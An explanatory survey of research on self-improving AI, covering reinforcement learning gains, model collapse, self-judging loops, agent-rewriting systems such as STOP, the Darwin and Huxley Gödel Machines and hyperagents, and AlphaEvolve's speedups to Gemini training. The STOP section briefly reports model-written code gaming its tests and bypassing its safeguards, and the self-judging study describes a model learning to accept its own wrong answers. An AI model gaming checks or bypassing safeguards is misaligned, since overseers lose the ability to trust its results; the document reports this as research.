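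Reinforcement learning stalls when no attempt ever earns a reward, a problem that Apple's RLTL;DR addresses and *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) studies. Partial credit can get training past this point. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) took a model that never solved a family of programming tasks and first rewarded it for each test its programs passed, then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 steps the model solved under 1% of the tasks, and then its success rate climbed to nearly 100%. This is hard to describe as sharpening, because the individual test results gave the model much more feedback than a single pass or fail.

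Research in 2026 has mostly supported Yue and colleagues about the models that developers release. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) compared 20 released models of up to 32 billion weights with the reasoning models they were trained from. Yang split each gain into three parts: finishing before the length limit, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight attempts. On four sets of physics and mathematics problems, the third part never added more than 2.1 points. Of the 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, just 3.5% held up when Yang resampled or read the answers. However, the starting models had already learned long reasoning from other training, so reinforcement learning may have had less to add. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that applying reinforcement learning directly to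 a partly pre-trained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. When the model was first fine-tuned on worked solutions, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

A second study from October 2026 suggests that "sharpening" is too simple a description of what reinforcement learning does, even on familiar mathematics. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a model with 4 billion weights whose score on 120 AIME problems had risen from 10.0% to 19.3% through reinforcement learning. They first tried to get the same gain by sharpening the original model, sampling from its probabilities raised to the fourth power. This helped on the easier MATH problems but not consistently on AIME.

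They then had the original model write the text, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed. This happened at about 4% of positions. Accuracy reached 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the trained model's gain. Forcing the original to begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, recovered 35%. Using the original's top-ranked token where the models disagreed recovered about half, so most of the rest depended on choices the original would not have made. The combination also solved 67.5% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Reinforcement learning's gain in accuracy can therefore be separated from its loss of variety, at least when both models run together.

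On this evidence, reinforcement learning usually makes a model more reliable at what it could already do. It can also build new skills from old ones if some of the training tasks are just within the model's reach. Greater reliability is itself valuable, since an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step task only 12% of the time, but raising per-step accuracy to 99% increases that to 82%. A more reliable model will also occasionally solve harder problems, which can then become the next training tasks. Nobody has shown where this process stops. The studies used fairly small open models, so they don't establish a limit on what much larger training runs can achieve.

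### Model collapse

In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Shumailov and colleagues reported an effect related to the narrowing that Yue and colleagues measured, but more extreme. They trained a series of language models, each on text generated by the one before. Rare content disappeared first, and later models drifted towards repetitive nonsense. The researchers called this model collapse.

Part of the cause is sampling error. If a model uses some phrase in one text out of 1,000 and writes 1,000 texts for its successor, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the phrase. A successor that copies the frequencies in those texts will then never use the phrase, and neither will any later model. These losses add up because nothing restores the missing material.

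Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, that the result depended on discarding the old data. In their experiments, models trained only on the latest synthetic text got steadily worse, while models trained on the original data plus all the synthetic text so far did not. They proved a version of this for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, but if the data accumulate, it never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

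Developers can keep their original data when they train on synthetic text, which removes the strongest reason to think that such training must end in collapse. Keeping the old data preserves what the model knew, but improving beyond that level still requires some signal about which new outputs are better.

### Feedback inside a closed loop

In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind considers a closed system, which receives nothing from outside once it has started, while an outside observer judges whether it is improving. Schaul argues that such a system can master any ability if three conditions hold. Its feedback must be informative and stay in line with what the observer wants. The data it generates must cover a broad enough range of topics, rather than shrinking to a few familiar ones. It must also have enough capacity and computing power,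 which Schaul assumes in order to concentrate on the other two conditions.

Schaul proposes that language models play many "language games" with one another, each with its own rules and scoring. A narrow game can have a trustworthy score, whereas no single judge could reliably score all language. The argument has not been tested by experiment, and it depends mostly on the feedback condition. In a closed system the feedback comes from the system itself, so nothing inside the loop would reveal drift.

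A model that trains on its own judgments can quickly come to accept more of its answers without getting more of them right. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights answer GSM8K problems, judge its own answers without an answer key, and train to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou measured the true accuracy with a hidden answer key that played no part in the training. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while its accuracy stayed at about 20%.

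The judge was poor initially, accepting 65% of wrong answers and 96% of right ones. By the formula for kept answers, filtering with it would at first have raised accuracy from 21% to 28%, a gap of 7 points. In the run that Zhou examined most closely, the judge accepted 91% of wrong answers after training, and the gap had shrunk to about one point. Training had removed most of the benefit of filtering without making the model any better at mathematics. In their audit of published self-improvement claims, Chen and colleagues cite the study as a case where a loop's development score diverged from the quality it was meant to measure.

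Models from two other families, used as judges, also accepted more of the wrong answers than before, and a panel that required all three families to agree still accepted 55% of them. When the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, compared with 72% when Zhou only told it to recompute the answer. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself, but seeing a finished answer had biased its verdicts.

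Zhou deliberately made the problem severe by having the model answer with almost no reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers to exploit. When the model could reason, it was right about 84% of the time, and the acceptance rate exceeded accuracy by only about 9 points. The effect appeared in three of five runs with a model from Google's Gemma family. The remedy also needs a judge that can solve the problem, and on programming tasks it made matters worse for the smallest judge tested. When Zhou used the independent-answer check as the training reward, the false acceptances disappeared, but accuracy barely changed. Rewarding the model for matching the real answer key raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

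## Agents that rewrite the program around a fixed model, from 2023

People designed nearly all of the training procedures in the last three sections, and the models could not rewrite them. But a scaffold, the program around a model, is ordinary code, and the program that improves it can be too. A model that writes code can therefore try to improve both programs, and researchers from Microsoft and Stanford tested this in 2023.

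### STOP

Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, started from a short program called the seed improver. It takes another program, asks a language model for better versions, scores each one and returns the best. In symbols,

s′ = I(u, s, L)

where I is the improver, s is the program to improve, s′ is the result and L is the language model. The utility function, u, is a test that gives any program a score. The improver can run this test, and it also has a description of the test to pass on to the model.

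A good improver returns programs that score well. STOP therefore rates an improver by its average result on n tasks, each with its own test and starting program:

û(I) = (1/n) Σ u( I(u, s, L) )

The researchers call this the meta-utility. Since an improver is a program and û is a test that scores programs, an improver can also work on its own code:

I_t = I_{t−1}( û, I_{t−1}, L )

Here I_0 is the seed improver, and I_t is the improver after t rounds.

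The main task was a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each puzzle has a secret set of positions in a string of 10 bits. A string's label indicates whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong. A solution is a program that uses labelled strings to predict the labels of new ones.

In the first round, the seed improver sends its own code to GPT-4 and prompts it for better versions. Suppose one reply is an improver that keeps its three best programs and prompts GPT-4 for changes to each. To score this candidate, STOP runs it on the parity task. The candidate prompts GPT-4 for better parity programs and returns the best one it finds, which STOP tests on 20 puzzles. STOP does this five times and averages the results, because GPT-4's replies vary. If no other candidate scores higher, this one becomes I_1, which rewrites its own code in the second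 round.

GPT-4 is not shown the parity task while rewriting an improver, so it cannot tailor the improver to parity. But STOP selects improvers by how well they improve parity programs, and an improver that does this well may be worse at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues note that performance can therefore drop from one round to the next.

In five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new puzzles rose after one to three rounds. Some of this gain could have come simply from repeated revision. A hand-written improver that kept revising its best program until it ran out of model calls scored 64.2%, compared with about 61% for the seed improver.

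With GPT-3.5, the average score fell, and only 3 of 25 runs improved by at least 3%. Its ideas were often sensible, but its code was too simple or wrong. The seed improver initially did better with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4, so weak parity programs did not cause the decline. Scores also fell with the open model Mixtral, but more slowly, because many of its changes were harmless edits such as better documentation. This kind of recursion seems to need a model with some minimum level of programming skill.

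The researchers then tested one of the better improvers from the GPT-4 runs, taken after four rounds, on five tasks that had not been used to develop it.

| Task | Starting program | After the seed improver | After the improved improver |
|---|---|---|---|
| String puzzle from a programming contest | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% |
| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| 3-SAT (making a logical formula true) | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% |
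| Maxcut (dividing a network in two) | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| Parity with no wrong labels | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% |

This comparison has the form of a swap test because both improvers start from the same program. The improver gain ranges from 1.5 to 53.9 points across the five tasks. This is good evidence that STOP can produce a better improver, but the researchers chose a successful one, so the table doesn't show what a typical run would achieve.

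GPT-4 most often proposed beam search, which keeps several of the best attempts and builds on each of them. It also proposed genetic algorithms, simulated annealing, which accepts some worse versions early in a search and becomes stricter later, and improving a program one function at a time. These are mostly standard algorithms, but GPT-4 applied them in new ways. Its training data ended in September 2021, before anyone had published the scaffold that its beam search most resembled. In a small share of cases, the models' code gamed its tests or bypassed its safeguards.

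Zelikman and colleagues say of STOP that "this is not full recursive self-improvement" because the language model never changes. STOP does qualify by a looser standard, since its improver gets better on small puzzles for a few rounds, but the fixed model limits how good the improver can become.

Two Google DeepMind methods from 2023 apply the same idea to prompts, the written instructions given to a model. In OPRO, a model receives earlier prompts with their scores and tries to write a better one. In Promptbreeder, a model varies a pool of prompts by following a second set of instructions, which also evolve. Zelikman and colleagues distinguish STOP from both by saying that those methods improve prompts rather than scaffolds. The distinction is less sharp for Promptbreeder, because its evolving instructions for changing prompts are part of its improver.

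### Agents that design agents

In 2024 researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) extended the search from prompts to whole agents. In their Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), an unchanging "meta-agent" writes the code for a new agent, a benchmark scores that agent, and the meta-agent uses the result to write the next one.

The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison built at the University of Bristol in 2025, both performs coding tasks and improves its own code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the agent with the best benchmark results so far becomes the improver. One of its components proposes a change based on the record of earlier versions, another edits the agent's code, and the system then checks the new version and reruns the benchmark.

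SICA always builds on the best agent so far, so it can miss improvements that take more than one change. For example, a new search tool might lower an agent's score at first because the agent uses it poorly. SICA would then go back to the old version, even if one more change would have made the tool very useful.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), which a UBC group developed at about the same time, also has an agent edit its own code. It judges the edits by benchmark scores instead of the proofs that the Gödel machine requires. It keeps an archive of every agent that still works, including agents that score worse than their parents.

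1. The DGM picks a parent from the archive.
2. OpenAI's o1 model reads the record of a task the parent failed, including the official tests, and describes one general improvement to the agent.
3. The parent makes this change in a copy of its own code, which becomes the child.
4. The child attempts 10 benchmark tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more and joins the archive. On SWE-bench, the strongest agents attempt another 140.

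The chance of picking a given parent is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent has solved and n is the number of its working children. The first factor favours agents that score well, and the second favours those the search has neglected. For example, an agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets 0.12, so the DGM is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

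The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Over 80 rounds, the DGM's agents learned to view a few lines at a time and replace short pieces of text. They also tried again if a patch was empty or changed only the tests, and made several patches and called the model again to choose one. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

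The DGM raised its score on SWE-bench from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open-source agent that the benchmark's organisers had checked was designed by people and scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks.

The DGM used these tasks to choose its agents, so the 50.0% is a development score and may overstate how well the agents do on other tasks. Results on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, suggest how large this effect might be. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, most of which the search had not used.

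Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the improvements carried over to other settings. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the first agent solved 19.0% with the same model. But with each of two Claude models, the agent developed on Polyglot with o3-mini beat the first agent by little more than one percentage point. The researchers treat this result as further evidence that the improvements generalize, although such a small gain hardly supports that claim.

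They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent, as in SICA | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| First agent makes every change, as in ADAS | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always edits the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Without the archive, the system made almost no progress. An improver that never changed still raised the SWE-bench score by 19 points, so most of the 30-point gain didn't require recursion. Letting the improver change added another 11 points. The similar difference on Polyglot is probably not due to chance, because three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

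However, the researchers gave each version the same number of rounds, but their costs differed. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, while the runs with a fixed improver or no archive cost about $10,000 each. A fairer comparison would have given the fixed improver another $12,000, although its progress had already slowed considerably.

Another result supports the idea that the agents got better at editing themselves. In the full DGM, 51.3% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the first agent made every change. This measures only whether an agent still worked after an edit, not whether the edit was worth making. Throughout, o1 rather than the agents decided what to change.

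### Choosing agents by their descendants

The DGM favours parents that score well, on the assumption that good bug fixers are also good at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia questioned this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026, first released in 2025).

The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) judges an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants:

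clade score = tasks solved by the whole clade / tasks attempted by the whole clade

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its two children solve 20 each, while agent B solves 24 and its two children solve 33 each. Their clade scores are 39% for A and 50% for B, so the HGM would tend to edit B. The DGM would be almost twice as likely to edit A as B, because A's own score is higher and both have two children.

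To pick a parent, the HGM draws a random success rate for each agent from the range that its clade's results make plausible, then picks the agent with the highest draw. An agent with few results has a wide range, so it still has a chance of being picked. The HGM also tests agents one task at a time and can stop testing an agent that keeps failing. Testing accounts for much of the cost of these searches. At the DGM's estimated price of $350 for 60 tasks, testing its roughly 40 working agents on 60 tasks each would cost about $14,000.

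Wang and colleagues prove that perfect knowledge of a clade's future would be enough to reproduce the original Gödel machine's decisions. The result assumes, among other things, that proofs use no resources and that only the final agent's score matters. The HGM only estimates a clade's future from past results, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

They also measured how well each method's ratings of agents predicted the best score any descendant reached. The correlation for the DGM was 0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. For the HGM, it was 0.78 and 0.63 after the researchers excluded the results most directly tied to the outcome. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to which agents are worth developing. However, these correlations do not isolate an agent's skill as an improver, because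 older agents have had more time to produce a good descendant.

In the main comparison, all three systems started with the same agent and the same models, and each could attempt 800 tasks in total.

| System | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Processor-hours | Polyglot | Processor-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
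| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The HGM's lead over the DGM on SWE-bench is two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. Its saving in time is much larger, but some of that comes from running many jobs in parallel without making processors wait, which has nothing to do with clades. SICA hit repeated errors on SWE-bench after 360 attempts, so its score comes from less than half a run.

A longer run on all 500 tasks in the human-filtered SWE-bench raised the score of an agent using GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from another version of SWE-bench that the search had not used, the improved agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for the initial agent. SWE-agent, a leading agent designed by people, scored 39.6% with the same model. The claim of "human-level" agent design is therefore fair in the sense that the improved agent and SWE-agent scored about the same.

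Other researchers have tried to further reduce the cost of testing. ELITE, the system in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), uses no benchmark results while its agents evolve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while working on a bug.

### Making the improvement procedure editable

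In the DGM, o1 diagnosed failures by following instructions that people had written. An agent could not change those instructions, and they made sense only for programming. The DGM also relies on the assumption that an agent that gets better at its tasks gets better at editing its own code. This assumption fails in other subjects, since learning to write better poems does not teach an agent to edit code.

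*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, removed both limits. A hyperagent is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a meta-agent that edits the program. Because the meta-agent is part of the program it edits, it can rewrite itself. The system keeps the archive, and in the main experiments people still set the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents.

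On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM had, although nobody had designed them for coding. The researchers then ran the system for 100 rounds on two other tasks together: predicting whether a conference accepted a research paper, and writing a reward function to train a simulated four-legged robot. The robot's goal was to walk forward during the search and to raise its body as high as possible in the final test, which works best if it jumps. The table gives median scores over five runs on held-out tasks.

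| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed meta-agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The gains on paper decisions look larger than they are because the first agent scored 0.0 for answering in the wrong format. Random guesses in the right format would score about 0.5. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant on either task. The result still matters because the hyperagents reached that level without anyone adapting the improvement procedure for them.

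The researchers then ran a swap test. From each of the five runs, they took a hyperagent whose descendants had improved a lot and moved it to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The meta-agent had 50 rounds to improve a task agent but could not change itself. They also moved each part of the hyperagent separately.

| Moved from the earlier runs | Median gain in grading accuracy |
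|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 |
| Meta-agent only | 0.620 |
| Both | 0.630 |

The evolved meta-agent, which had learned its skills on quite different tasks, did far better than the original when both began with the same task agent and ran for the same number of rounds. During the earlier runs, the hyperagents had added score tracking across versions and a memory for lessons. In one entry, the meta-agent recorded that one version rejected too many papers while another was better balanced, and planned to combine their strengths.

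The original meta-agent, however, was deliberately simple and so a weak baseline. The task agent also started out giving answers in the wrong format again, so fixing that must account for some of the 0.620 gain. When the researchers ran the full system for 200 rounds on grading, it reached 0.640 when it started from the evolved hyperagents and 0.610 when it started from the original agent, a difference that was not significant. The evolved hyperagents led to good results sooner, but there is little evidence that they led to better final results. The researchers say that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

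### Changing the evaluator

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers that Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed study improvement measured against a fixed outside standard. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let part of the standard change as well. The name comes from the biological hypothesis that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

Their system, the RQGM, evolves agents that do tasks alongside agents that judge the results, such as a programmer and a code reviewer. It divides the search into periods called epochs. During an epoch, one reviewer scores all the programmers' patches while other reviewers compete to replace it. The system tests the reviewers on a fixed set of patches that people have already accepted or rejected. At the end of the epoch, a new reviewer takes over only if it did better than the current one on this set.

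Scores from different reviewers are not comparable, so the RQGM then deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer. It judges earlier work again only when the search returns to it. The fixed set of human decisions prevents the reviewers from gradually favouring whatever the programmers find easy, and prevents the system from choosing its own definition of success.

A changing evaluator could be most useful where no benchmark exists, such as in writing research papers. The researchers compared the RQGM with a version of hyperagents that used the HGM's search method and a fixed evaluator. At about the same search cost, a panel of four AI reviewers accepted 38.8% of the papers by the RQGM's writer and 21.8% of those by the other system's. One of the four reviewers had come from the RQGM, but the other three also accepted more of the RQGM's papers. The only reviewer written by hand accepted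 2% of them, compared with 1% of the other system's. No human reviewer read the papers, so these figures show only that the RQGM's writer was better at satisfying AI reviewers.

The RQGM also corrected a bias in its reviewers. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers 1.42 to 1.91 times as often as human-written ones. The researchers rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI papers that an old reviewer had accepted, until the acceptance rates for AI and human papers were about equal. Equal rates are not necessarily right, because nobody knows how good the AI papers were.

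The results for mathematical proofs are weaker. The RQGM's best prover averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people, but the standard errors were about 0.4. The human-designed system also produced more proofs that earned full marks.

The strongest evidence comes from programming, where the researchers scored the final agents on held-out tests. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long software engineering tasks, they ran both searches with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, then tested the resulting agents at all three reasoning settings. The table also shows the same model in a simple standard scaffold.

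| Reasoning setting | Simple scaffold | Fixed evaluator | RQGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

The two searches found similarly good agents at first, but the one with the fixed evaluator then stalled while the RQGM kept improving. The reviewer may have helped by providing an extra score for each patch. It may also have helped because 83% of the accepted changes to the agents' code affected parts that the programmer and reviewer shared, so an improvement for one could also help the other.

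The evolved scaffold helps less when the model reasons more. The RQGM leads the simple scaffold by 13.3 points at the low reasoning setting and by 2.7 at the high one. At the high setting, the agent from the fixed-evaluator search does slightly worse than the simple scaffold. The model could therefore achieve much of what these searches added at the low setting by reasoning for longer.

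## Google DeepMind's search for better algorithms, from FunSearch to AlphaEvolve

The agents in the last section rewrote the programs around language models. Google DeepMind has used a similar evolutionary search on other software, including code that Google runs when it trains its own models. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes one result as a case where "Gemini, through the capabilities of AlphaEvolve, optimizes its own training process". Google uses the result in production, so it has practical importance that a benchmark score lacks. How strongly it supports claims of self-improvement depends on how large the gain was and what exactly improved.

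### FunSearch

AlphaEvolve grew out of FunSearch, a system that searches for short Python functions (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*). A person writes most of a program, leaves one function for the search to improve, and supplies an evaluator that scores any version. FunSearch shows a language model two of the better functions so far, and the model writes a third. If the new function works, it joins a pool of functions divided into separate "islands". Every four hours, the system clears the worse half of the islands and restarts each with a good function from a surviving island. The researchers drew about a million samples from Codey, a fast Google model, without training it on any of the results. One problem was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a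 line. FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any known before, but in only 4 of 140 runs. It also found rules for packing items into boxes as they arrive. With 100,000 items, the best rule used 0.03% more boxes than a theoretical minimum, compared with 3.79% for a standard rule.

### How AlphaEvolve works

FunSearch changed 10 to 20 lines of code at a time, and each program had to be scored within about 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language, and scoring can take hours on many AI chips. It also uses much stronger models, so thousands of samples from them are enough.

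1. A person supplies a working program and puts markers around the parts that may change. The rest stays fixed.
2. The person also writes an evaluator, which runs the program and returns one or more scores. For a geometry problem it may only have to measure a shape, while for a machine-learning problem it may have to train a network and test it.
3. The system picks a parent program from its database, along with a few others as inspiration.
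4. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores, some instructions, and any background material the person has provided, such as research papers. A model can write some of the instructions too, and these evolve in a database of their own.
5. Gemini replies with edits. Each edit quotes the lines to find and gives the lines to put in their place. The fast Gemini 2.0 Flash supplies most of the ideas, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro supplies occasional better ones.
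6. The system applies the edits to the parent, and the evaluator scores the resulting child. It can start with easy tests and move on to harder ones only if the child does well. A model judge can add a score for a quality that is hard to program, such as simplicity.
7. Promising children enter the database. It favours high scores but also preserves different kinds of program, so that the search does not settle on one idea too early.

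Suppose the program packs items into boxes of size 10 as they arrive, and the marked part is the rule for choosing a box. The program opens a new box only when an item fits in none of the open ones. The evaluator runs the rule on two sequences of items and returns minus the total number of boxes used, so fewer boxes give a higher score.

| Rule for choosing among boxes with room | Boxes for 5, 7, 3, 5 | Boxes for 6, 5, 1, 4, 4 | Score |
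|---|---|---|---|
| Start: the first box | 3 | 3 | −6 |
| Round 1, first reply: the fullest box | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| Round 1, second reply: the emptiest box | 3 | 2 | −5 |
| Round 2: a box the item fills exactly, or else the emptiest | 2 | 2 | −4 |

In the first round, the system sends the starting program to Gemini twice. Each reply contains a program that uses one box fewer than the starting program, on a different sequence, and both programs enter the database. In the second round, the "fullest box" program is the parent and the "emptiest box" program is the inspiration. Gemini receives the code and scores of both and proposes a combination. On the second sequence, the combined program puts the 6 and the 5 into separate boxes, leaving a space of 4 in one and 5 in the other. The 1 fills neither box exactly, so it goes into the emptier one, and each box now has room for exactly one of the 4s.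 No rule could use fewer than two boxes, because the items in each sequence add up to 20.

A search that kept only one program would have discarded one of the two ideas after the first round. Many of the rules FunSearch found for this problem worked in much the same way, putting an item in a nearly full box only when the fit was tight.

### Mathematical results and ablations

Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, from a method Volker Strassen published in 1969.

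The researchers ran ablations on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both tasks, AlphaEvolve did worse when it started every prompt from the original program instead of from evolved ones, and when the prompts lacked background material. Three further changes, tested on matrix multiplication, each lowered the score too: using only one small model, letting the search edit only a single function, and switching off the evolving instructions. The paper averages the results over three runs but presents them only as curves, so it is hard to say how much each part contributes.

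Two of these findings are relevant to recursive self-improvement. AlphaEvolve performed worse when it used only a small model, which suggests that it will improve as Gemini does. It also evolves the instructions it gives the model, so a small part of the system changes during a search, although people designed the procedure that changes it.

### Savings in Google's own systems

Four of AlphaEvolve's results affect the computing that Google's AI depends on.

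| What AlphaEvolve changed | What Google compared it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How a matrix-multiplication program used to train Gemini divides up its work | Rule written by Google's experts | 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's training time by 1% |
| Code that computes attention when a large transformer runs | The compiler's already optimised code | 32% faster |
| Rule for assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Rule already in use | Recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources |
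| Arithmetic circuit for a coming AI chip | Highly optimised existing design | Removed unnecessary bits; no figure for the saving |

The first result speeds up Gemini's training. A chip can't hold a very large matrix in its fast memory, so a small, highly tuned program called a kernel splits the matrix into tiles and works through them. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices and on details of the chip. Google collected the matrix shapes its engineers used, gave AlphaEvolve half of them to develop a rule for choosing the tile size, and tested the rule on the other half. The rule only changes how the kernel divides the work, so the speedup doesn't come from the new 48-multiplication method.

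A 23% speedup reduces the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that shortens training by 1%, the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would save only about 5%. Google would have to find most further savings in other parts of the system.

The attention result applies to a model that is already trained, so it lowers the cost of answering users but not the cost of training. Google DeepMind's launch announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), rounds the figure differently, giving it as "up to" 32.5%.

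The data-centre problem resembles the packing example, except that each job needs both processor time and memory. A machine that runs out of memory can't take more jobs, even if its processors are idle. Google tested the new rule in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then installed it everywhere and measured the effect again. The 0.7% is therefore the best supported of the four results. It is also the least specific to AI, because these data centres run many kinds of services, including search and email.

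The circuit result is weaker than it sounds, because the final chip would probably have had the same saving anyway. Google's chip designers confirmed that the change was correct, but the software that turns such designs into chips had independently found the same saving. Novikov and colleagues argue reasonably that it helps to find such savings earlier in the design process.

A year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's report on the system's impact, described the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. In the report, the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, calls one of its circuits "so counterintuitive yet efficient that it was integrated directly into the silicon". The report does not identify the circuit or give its savings. If Dean means the circuit from 2025, his description is generous, because that change removed unnecessary bits. The report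 also credits AlphaEvolve with finding better rules for managing a chip's fast memory in two days, while earlier efforts had taken people months.

The 2026 report's only figures on model training come from customers, and it gives no new figure for Gemini. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and improved the model's quality. Schrödinger, which makes chemistry software, sped up the training and use of its models about fourfold. These gains are far larger than Gemini's 1%, probably because Google's engineers had already spent years tuning their own code.

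### Learning algorithms designed with AlphaEvolve

In 2026 Google DeepMind researchers also used AlphaEvolve to look for better learning methods, rather than just faster code for existing ones, as the company had earlier with AutoML-Zero and DiscoRL. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) did this for games with hidden information, such as poker, in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*.

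One of their starting points was counterfactual regret minimisation, in which a program plays a game against itself many times. At each decision, it adds up its regret for every action, which is how much better that action would have done than what it played. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regrets. Its average strategy over all the rounds should get steadily harder to exploit. The researchers let AlphaEvolve rewrite how the method accumulates regrets, turns them into a strategy, and averages the strategies. They scored each version by the exploitability of its final strategy, meaning how much players could gain by switching to their best possible reply.

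The search used four small games. The evolved algorithm had lower exploitability than every human-designed competitor on 15 of 18 games, which included those four. Li and colleagues then reduced it to three core ideas. On the four training games, the simpler version's exploitability was typically about 6.3 times as high as the evolved algorithm's. On the other 14, it was typically 24% lower. Much of the evolved code had therefore adapted to the training games and made the algorithm slightly worse on others. A second search, on a different family of algorithms, also produced an algorithm that people could simplify while improving its performance on new games.

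One of the three core ideas, leaving strategies from the first 500 rounds out of the average, may not generalize. The search scored every candidate after exactly 1,000 rounds, and a 500-round delay might suit only runs of that length. Li and colleagues report only one AlphaEvolve run for each family of algorithms, and they recommend using such systems to propose ideas for researchers to test and simplify.

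*Mining Generalizable Activation Functions* (2026) describes a search closer to the design of language models. An activation function is the simple formula that each unit in a neural network applies to its input. AlphaEvolve proposed new formulas, and the evaluator scored each one by training small networks with it on artificial data. A search that needs thousands of scores cannot train a copy of Gemini for each one, so it has to use small networks, whose results may not carry over to large models.

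### Cheaper training and better models

Gemini wrote code that speeds up the training of later Gemini models, and Google kept the code. This is a feedback loop, but the faster kernel does the same calculations as the old one, so it makes a model cheaper to train without making it more capable. Google saves one day on a 100-day training run. It could use that day to train the model a little longer or to run more experiments, but the benefit would be the same as having 1% more computing power.

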